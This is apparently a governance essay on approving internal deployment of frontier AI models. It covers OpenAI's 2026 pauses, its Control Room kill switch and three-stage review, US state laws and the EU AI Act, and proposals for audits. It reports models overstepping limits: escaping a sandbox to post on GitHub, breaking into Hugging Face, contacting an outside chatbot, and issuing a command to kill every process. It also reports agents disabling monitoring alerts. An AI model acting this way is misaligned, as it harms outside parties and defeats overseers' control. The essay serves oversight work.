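OpenAI tightened its rules on internal models in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. It interrupted internal use, testing or training several times that year, and in November it published a process with a safety review before each stage of a model's use. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, although METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the most serious incident.

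### What OpenAI had authorised

The mildest interruption involved a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods. In May, the company announced that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, added that the model had also misbehaved during limited, monitored use inside the company. In one task, it was allowed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions.

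OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it then replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its working environment. No safeguard stopped the command, which failed because it timed out. The damage would have stayed within that environment, which may explain the low rating.

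After this test, OpenAI restored limited access. It doesn't name the person or body that approved the first internal use, the pause or the renewed access.

In *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Transformer reported that no law obliged OpenAI to withdraw the model and calculated that the company disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it a good sign that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though doing so hurt its own research. He has a point, since somebody at OpenAI could evidently stop a model that colleagues wanted to keep using, but we don't know whether stopping it required one person or several.

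A day after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack with their safeguards removed. The test was supposed to run in an environment cut off from the internet, so the authorisation covered attacks on practice targets but not contact with any other company.

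Transformer counts both incidents as failures of internal deployment. Under the three stages OpenAI later published, the hacking test looks more like research, because nobody had given the models to staff for ordinary work. An approval rule that starts when staff get a model for daily work would have covered the mathematics model but not the one that attacked Hugging Face.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it has investigated openly and that every major lab has identified the same problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

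### The pauses of August and September

On 7 August OpenAI decided it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a rule that seems stricter than the partial pause. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. The partial pause is compatible with this rule if the new requirements were those standards, or if "cannot rule out" does not amount to a finding that the model is Critical. OpenAI itself decides whether either condition is met.

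Later that month the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that it halted research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. This amounts to approving each job, which is much narrower than approving a model by name.

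If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours after that, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the August rule's time limit applied to this alarm, staff took about five times as long as they were allowed. OpenAI may have classed the alarm as less serious, but a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment is about as clear a breach as such a rule could cover.

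OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports.

OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's safety standards required more time, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This suggests that those standards can delay the release of a commercially valuable model. It is weaker evidence that they can delay internal deployment, since a lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally.

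### A veto over training

OpenAI's clearest statement that one person can refuse approval is about training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which give a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this standard "an aspirational north star".

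Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. The report lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a stronger check than a majority vote, because the people who want the run can't outvote the one who objects. But vetoes can also hold up good runs. If three reviewers each wrongly block one good run in 20, independently of one another, together they hold up about 14% of good runs. A lab could probably tolerate that because it has few frontier runs.

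The review's weakness is that its independence rests mostly on the head of safety. The head of research presumably wants the run to go ahead, and the chief scientist may well want it too. OpenAI tries to correct for this by making the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That should help prevent carelessness, but it helps less when a manager honestly believes the run is safe because she has spent a year preparing it.

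The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But one recommendation is relevant to internal use: OpenAI wants developers to be able to find every place where they used a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data or to grade other models' answers. If Tern's lab discovers in May that checkpoint 380 was faulty, withdrawing the approval stops new use. But checkpoint 380 may already have graded a million answers that went into training checkpoint 412, and nobody would know without a record of where it was used.

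### Checking every job

By November OpenAI had built part of this into its computers. It announced a system called Control Room on 9 November, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and the job gets an ID from Control Room. If the model will act as an agent, the job must be linked to an approved safety case.
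2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model.
3. That software asks Control Room whether the job is still authorised, and refuses the request if it isn't.

If Control Room fails, the software refuses everything. According to The Insider, OpenAI also continually looks for models running outside the system. These choices are sensible because researchers often rewrite their own programs, so a check inside those programs would soon disappear.

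OpenAI says the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. In September, most of the delay came before anyone gave that instruction, so the larger improvement is a rule, described by 日本時事新聞, that now stops the job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. With detection after 15 minutes and a stop 35 seconds later, the September job would have ended in under 16 minutes.

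Control Room resembles the launch check that Google runs on its Borg system, except that it authorises a job rather than a program. As Raj describes it, the software checks whether job 7,041 may continue. It would need a further check to confirm that the job has loaded the checkpoint named in its safety case. Control Room runs on OpenAI's research systems and the company plans to extend it, so it may not yet cover the assistants that staff use for everyday work.

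### Three stages, with a review before each advance

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in isolated environments. Internal deployment begins when employees start using it for practical work.

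Stix and colleagues had recommended in April 2025 that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and test for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own goals, before that use begins. OpenAI's process now does roughly what they asked. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of the evidence at each stage:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines, with no live internet during frontier training | Repeated attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out; monitoring of all frontier model activity |
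| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model; replays of past coding sessions; the same misuse filters as the public version |
| External deployment | Customers' own systems and data | Further safety evaluations and automated attacks; a published system card; outside testing of the most capable models; a look back at alarms raised during internal use |

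OpenAI regards the step from research to internal deployment as a major change in risk. As the middle column shows, a model that had no live internet connection during training can now read staff messages and access the code that will be used to build its successor. After this step, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour, filters and monitoring. Staff who use Codex, its programming tool, must normally also turn on an automatic reviewer that sends actions that look risky back to them.

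The tests before this step have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's 24-hour review, including the reliance on replays of old sessions. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations did not capture the behaviour that later appeared when it gave staff the mathematics model. 日本時事新聞 lists the kinds of test but no pass marks, so an outsider can't tell how bad a result would have to be to keep a model in research.

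Monitoring is meant to make up for what the tests miss, but a model may be able to disable it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's lawsuit cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The review before internal deployment should therefore establish whether the model can switch off its own monitor. If it can, a month of internal use without alerts would be poor evidence for the review before external deployment.

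### What "may be reviewed" allows

OpenAI writes that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and that another body, the Safety and Security Committee, may oversee them. The SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Taken literally, "may" means that someone else makes the determination and a model can advance without the group's review. Suppose the head of the team that built Tern reads the test results, decides that checkpoint 412 is ready for staff, and doesn't consult the advisory group. Under this wording, she has followed the process. The sentence also leaves open who chooses which determinations the group sees. If the people who want the model choose, the group will tend to miss the cases where they were overconfident.

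The blog post's wording may just be loose. A company might reasonably skip the group for a small update to a model it has already reviewed, and a blog post need not list every exception. But the wording differs markedly from OpenAI's in 2023, when the company described the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft as a body that "approves" decisions to deploy models above a certain capability.

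The Preparedness Framework gives the advisory group a firmer role, but still no veto. The group recommends what safeguards a deployment needs, and "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". An appendix on decision-making defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates. Under these rules, one person can therefore approve a deployment that the whole advisory group opposed. The group does make the final decision on one matter, whether to publish an incident. Any employee can propose publication, and the group decides if people disagree.

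The board committee has more power, at least over releases. When OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee, it gave the committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. This is a real check on the chief executive, who doesn't sit above the board. But as Tweakers describes it, the power doesn't cover models that only staff use, because those are never released. It would be a small change for OpenAI to extend this power to the start of internal deployment and send the committee each decision before it takes effect.

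### Who signs, and for which weights

OpenAI's most formal document on the subject is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California's and the European Union's rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the concern is a model getting around oversight. If OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, it may approve the model for further development and internal use. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning.

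Recording those circumstances is a good idea that few of the other published rules include. An approval for Tern might depend on its being able only to read files. If somebody later wants to give Tern write access, the record would show that the old approval no longer applies.

The framework doesn't specify how many people must sign an approval for internal use. It lists "multi-party approval" with encryption and detailed logging as a way to protect unreleased weights. Like Anthropic's two-party control, this approval covers access to the weights, not the release of a model.

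The framework also does not mention checking that the weights on a server match the ones that passed review, though OpenAI may do this without publishing it. It partly addresses the problem of changing checkpoints. For models under European law, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if further training materially changes what a model can do, but OpenAI decides whether a change is material. Suppose staff at Tern's lab get checkpoint 412 in March and checkpoint 419 in April, after three weeks of extra training. If the lab decides that 419 is much the same model, nobody has to review it again, and the GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that such a judgement can be badly wrong.

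Outsiders might one day check some of these reviews. OpenAI has agreed to give four research organisations access to internal material, including model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the scope of that access very narrow.

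### Large-scale use at Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety case reviews, which already covered external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models that pass its thresholds for accelerating AI research. A governance body within the company has to find the safety case adequate before the deployment goes ahead. Google DeepMind has revised the framework repeatedly, so details may have changed since.

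This rule addresses the right danger, because a model that can do much of a lab's research creates risk mainly through internal use, whether or not the lab releases it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was weaker on this point. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with "High" hacking ability, but for a model with "High" ability to speed up AI research, its table of safeguards listed only security controls. OpenAI's November process closes much of that gap by requiring a review before any internal deployment. In August the company also said it planned to rewrite the framework.

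Scale is an awkward trigger for review because even a small trial can cause harm. OpenAI's mathematics model was in limited use when it published its results on GitHub, so a rule about large-scale deployment might never have applied to it. Scale also depends on what a company counts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem during the research stage. That project could be tiny in terms of the employees involved, but it includes more unsupervised activity than many companies' entire use of AI. A lab that uses such a trigger should count agents and permissions as well as people, and require a review when any one of them passes a limit.

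Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. The 2025 version of Meta's framework restricts models rated high risk to a core research team and rules out releasing them until Meta has reduced the risk. This limits internal use but doesn't require joint approval. xAI's 2025 framework deals mainly with misuse by outsiders and loss of control over a model. California's transparency law requires the frontier developers it covers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. As Transformer notes, the law sets no minimum standard for what they describe, so either company could comply without naming anyone who has to approve a model before its staff start using it.

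## Whether laws reach models used only inside the company

A company can drop its own rules on internal deployment unless a law requires it to keep them. Four sets of rules now apply to frontier models or soon will: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice. All four cover at least some internal use. California's and New York's laws don't specify who has to approve that use, and they don't require anyone to check that the weights on a server match the ones the company assessed. The other two don't appear to either.

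### California's SB 53

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend on how much computing power a company uses for training and how much it earns. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025. It sets no start date for these duties, so they took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's usual rule, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains.

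The law defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so a model that only staff use never needs one. Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model evading its developer's control in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company:

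- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight
- protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

The last item is the part of the law closest to Banerjee and Aarne's proposal. "Unreleased" probably refers to weights the company hasn't published, so the requirement would cover Tern's weights both before and after its launch. A lab could meet this requirement by describing how its servers check their weights against an approved hash, but it could also meet it by describing only its passwords and access controls.

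The law doesn't define "extensively". Tern's researchers gave checkpoint 380 write access to the lab's code for a month, but if only 20 people used it, the lab could argue that this use wasn't extensive and needed no review.

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. If staff start using checkpoint 412 the day after the lab sends a summary, the office may not learn of it for three months, and by then the lab may have replaced it.

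According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments weakened the bill by removing internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer secretly replaced checkpoint 412 with 395 and a colleague noticed a week later, the lab would probably not have to report the swap.

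The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. But violations include failing to follow the company's own framework. If Tern's lab writes in its framework that two directors must sign every internal release, it is legally bound to do that, even though the law doesn't require joint approval.

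This gives a careful lawyer a reason to prefer "may" to "must". The company can also withdraw a promise quite easily, because it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and justify the change. For example, Tern's lab could stop requiring the second signature on 1 May and tell the public on 31 May.

The law's whistleblower protections may do more to restrain executives. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A company can't punish these employees for telling the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share them every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. An engineer who notices the wrong hash on a server may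 not qualify for these protections, but California's general whistleblower law still applies to her.

### New York and Illinois

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the RAISE Act before the act took effect and copied much of California's law, including its thresholds, its definition of "deploy" and its undefined phrase about extensive internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

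New York is stricter in several ways. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. It also needs the regulator's agreement to send its internal risk summaries on a different schedule. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

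A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, even if only staff will use the model. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but doesn't have to list its models. The regulator would know that Tern's lab exists without knowing about Tern. Kwon and Casper also note that the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections like California's.

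The most useful difference may be that New York's regulator can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. It could presumably define "extensive" internal use, or ask who approved each internal deployment, without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law closely follows the other two states' definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it probably has the same gaps. A summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 mentions periodic summaries to the state and a framework that addresses risks from internal use.

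The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such requirement in any state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) says the duty to publish a framework and the first quarterly risk summaries also begin in 2028. The penalties match New York's. An auditor could check whether a lab had followed its own approval rule, whereas Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in California's or New York's law.

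### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, published the month before, sets out how companies that sign it will comply. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk.

Whether these rules reach internal use depends on a chain of reasoning, which Kwon and Casper set out:

1. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with tools and other software.
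2. A company that supplies a system for its "own use" puts it into service, which brings the system under the Act.
3. The rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, which sounds like selling it.
4. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, connects the two. If a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

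Staff rarely use a model on its own. The rules probably apply once Tern's lab connects the model to its code and lets staff in the EU work with it. This reading is reasonable, but it relies on a sentence in the preamble, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries are untested. The rules may also not cover a model used only by staff in California.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes into service. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a lab can't use the second exemption for a model that speeds up its commercial research, because that research is meant to lead to a product.

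Signatories to the Code must assess risks throughout a model's life and update their reports when its capabilities change materially. Access to additional tools is one example of such a change, and it fits checkpoint 380's write access better than anything in the state laws. But the company judges whether a change is material, and it can set its own risk tiers and acceptable level of risk.

Kwon and Casper also find that regulators would learn little about a purely internal model. They would mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its processes, because the company owes a detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should owe a Model Report too.

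Companies must also report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems. The Act's drafters added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared and didn't adapt the definition. An accident while training a model that isn't part of a system might therefore be hard to classify.

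The EU's fines are much larger than California's. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with revenue of $10 billion, that could mean $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

| Law | In force | Main sources of information about internal use | Maximum penalty |
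|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Confidential risk summaries every three months; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, plus a register of developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Periodic risk summaries; incident reports; a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
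| EU AI Act and Code | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | A high-level framework; incident reports; perhaps a Model Report | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Two readings of "deploy"

In Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about the law. They examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU to see whether their wording could cover internal deployment. They found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and a few definitions expressly included internal use.

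Kwon and Casper reached a more pessimistic conclusion in January 2026. They compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three kinds of gap in all of them: the scope is unclear, the assessments can't keep up with models that change constantly, and regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist.

The two reviews differ partly because they asked different questions. Stix and colleagues looked for interpretations that could bring internal use within a law, while Kwon and Casper asked whether a company could still escape oversight in practice. The laws had also changed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act now expressly limit "deploy" to making a model available to third parties, so the word can't be read to cover internal use. Both laws deal with internal use in separate clauses.

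The federal bill would require developers of advanced models to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would prohibit them from deploying a model unless they comply. But it defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition wouldn't apply to a model used only inside the company. Officials also couldn't request Tern's weights unless they knew the model existed.

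The reviews agree more closely on EU law, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Kwon and Casper rely heavily on a December 2025 analysis by Matteo Pistillo, one of Stix's co-authors at Apollo.

Kwon and Casper are the better guide to the state laws, because an explicit definition leaves little room for interpretation. Their point about constant change is also hard to rebut. A lab might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February, judging each change too small to report. By March the model could be very different, and the lab may also have made several variants, each changing in its own way. If companies had to record the hash of every version in use, a regulator could at least see how often the weights had changed since the assessment, though not whether the changes mattered.

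### Apollo's plan for oversight inside the company

Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, although a legislature could adopt them. A company would test a model for scheming, then decide who may use it and under what conditions. It would grant access in tiers, based on what each person needs and perhaps on security clearance.

Tern might have three tiers of access. All staff could ask it questions, a smaller group of engineers could let it edit code on isolated machines, and a few named researchers could let it start training runs. Moving up a tier would need a new decision even if the weights stayed the same.

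The Internal Deployment Team and the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would enforce these limits through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also write a system card before using a model internally, share safety information with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies.

Stix and colleagues drew on the rules for other dangerous work, especially work with biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. Those rules often restrict who can handle the material inside an organisation, long before anyone sells a product. Stix and colleagues also suggest that governments could offer companies access to energy and better security in exchange for more openness, which might persuade a company that would resist a legal duty.

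The approval board would be more useful if the law required the company to send the board's decisions to a regulator, along with the hash of each checkpoint. The chief executive then couldn't quietly ignore the board's refusal to approve a model.

### The case for regulating internal use

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says that safeguards must cover risky uses inside companies as well as public releases. A common reason for this view is that internal use can harm people outside the company. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Transformer reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared an escaped model to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. People outside the company never agreed to take that risk, and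 they can't protect themselves from a model they don't know about.

Another reason is that internal models help to build the next ones. Transformer describes how a capable model could sabotage research by changing a few numbers, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards approaches that won't work. Whether current models would do this is much less certain than whether they can escape a test environment. If one did, a review at public release would come too late, as it would for a model with a secret loyalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

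Other industries already accept oversight before a product reaches the public. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. They also argue that extending the rules to internal use needn't require new ones. A company that already has to apply certain safeguards to a model it sells could apply comparable ones when its own staff use a comparable model.

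They think such rules need credible penalties, and suggest fines that rise with revenue, a ban on external releases until the company's internal use complies, or personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. Personal liability would be most relevant to an executive who overrides an approval, since the company would pay a fine.

### The case against

Critics have good reason to worry about the burden on research. If a lab tries 200 experimental checkpoints a week and a law requires two reviewers to spend an hour on each, the reviews would occupy ten full-time staff, and an hour is far too short for a serious evaluation. An article in Lawfare warns that licensing models before release could stifle innovation and harm American companies as they compete with China. Labs would need licences for internal use much more often, so the same objection would be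 stronger.

However, the burden depends on the rule. California's quarterly summaries should cost a company with $500 million in revenue very little. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has proposed a common reporting standard for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, which could save companies from writing several versions of the same report.

Disclosure also carries risks. A detailed account of how a lab uses its best model could reveal its research methods to competitors, or help a foreign intelligence service choose a target. Kwon and Casper accept this concern but note that regulators already handle confidential information from banks, nuclear plants and drug companies. California exempts the internal risk summaries from its public records law and limits access to officials with a specific need to know.

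Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a weight check, because a regulator would learn little from a list of approved hashes beyond how often the lab updated its models.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can say exactly when testing becomes use. A researcher might ask Tern to fix a bug in the lab's training code, just to see whether it can. If the fix works and she keeps it, Tern has also done part of the lab's work. If staff give Tern a little more to do each week, there may be no single day when it changes from an experiment to an everyday tool. A law that treats every test as deployment will slow ordinary research, but if the law exempts everything a company calls research, a lab that uses AI mainly for research could exempt almost all of its internal use.

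Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on whether the company relies on a model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would then have to trust the company's description of how it uses the model. The alternative is a fixed threshold, such as one based on the total computing power a model has used to produce answers. That is easier to verify, but a model with write access to the wrong system could do serious harm well below the threshold.

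Permissions might be a better trigger than either. A law could require approval before a model can change production code, reach the internet or start a training run. Access systems would record when the lab granted each permission, so an inspector wouldn't have to decide whether a researcher was testing Tern or using it.

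## Internal and outside audits of deployment

Someone has to check that people follow an approval rule, whether the company chose the rule or a law imposed it. At banks and listed companies, internal auditors do part of this work by examining how the company controls its risks and reporting to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers use internal auditors too.

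### An internal auditor who answers to the board

A chief audit executive plans what to examine, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves the plan, so the head of research can't quietly drop release decisions from it. Gomez and colleagues would protect auditors from the managers they audit by keeping the auditors separate from the product and safety teams and making sure their incentives don't depend on launches. People who recently helped design a control would have to wait before auditing it.

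If Toner's account is right, an auditor who reported directly to the board would have helped at OpenAI in 2022. The auditor could have read the joint safety board's records and told the directors which GPT-4 enhancements it had actually approved. Reporting to the board would help less at a company whose chief executive dominates it.

Internal auditors could examine the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls, logs and weight protection), and how the company makes decisions. Findings about the model go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways to attack it. Those about decision-making last longest, but they can mislead if the auditor reads only the policies. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling security incidents before its 2017 breach but had left known flaws unpatched.

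Their list of evidence includes several tests that would suit an approval rule. An auditor would use cryptographic checks to compare the model version that the evaluators tested with the one in production. She would search the board's minutes for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, and look for cases where the safety framework had stopped or changed a deployment. If she found no such cases, the framework might still be useful, but she would have good reason to ask what it would take for a deployment to be refused.

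Internal auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, some of them long after they came out. They suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, and automated checks that run continuously. Comparing hashes would suit the automated checks well.

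Such audits remain a proposal. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, and outside evaluators mostly didn't examine how companies used models internally before release. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive material each one sees.

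### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider an internal audit team too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own. They propose outside audits at four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
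|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents. Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed models; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments. Months at least | The company followed its release procedure for this deployment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
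| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; any decision or process. Several years | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several separate teams. Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography |

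AAL-2 is the level that matters most for joint approval. At AAL-1 the auditor relies largely on what the company tells her. At AAL-2 she reads release checklists and records of disputes, asks staff how decisions really happen, and confirms that the models she examined are the ones in use. But she still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. If a chief executive hid an unapproved model, it would probably take an AAL-3 audit to find it.

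Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They didn't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet, and tentatively gave 2027 as the earliest date for both.

The audits include internal deployment because an accurate assessment of one model may not hold for the company as a whole. A developer has many checkpoints, customised variants and internal tools, some with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only the public version of Tern might give it a good report without knowing that checkpoint 380 existed.

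They include decision-making because it helps the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on the launch. They also want each certificate to specify the model version and settings it covers, and to lapse if either changes materially. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what she couldn't see.

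### An audit of one deployment

Suppose an outside auditor visits Tern's lab in April to find out whether the lab followed its two-director rule when it gave checkpoint 412 to its staff in March.

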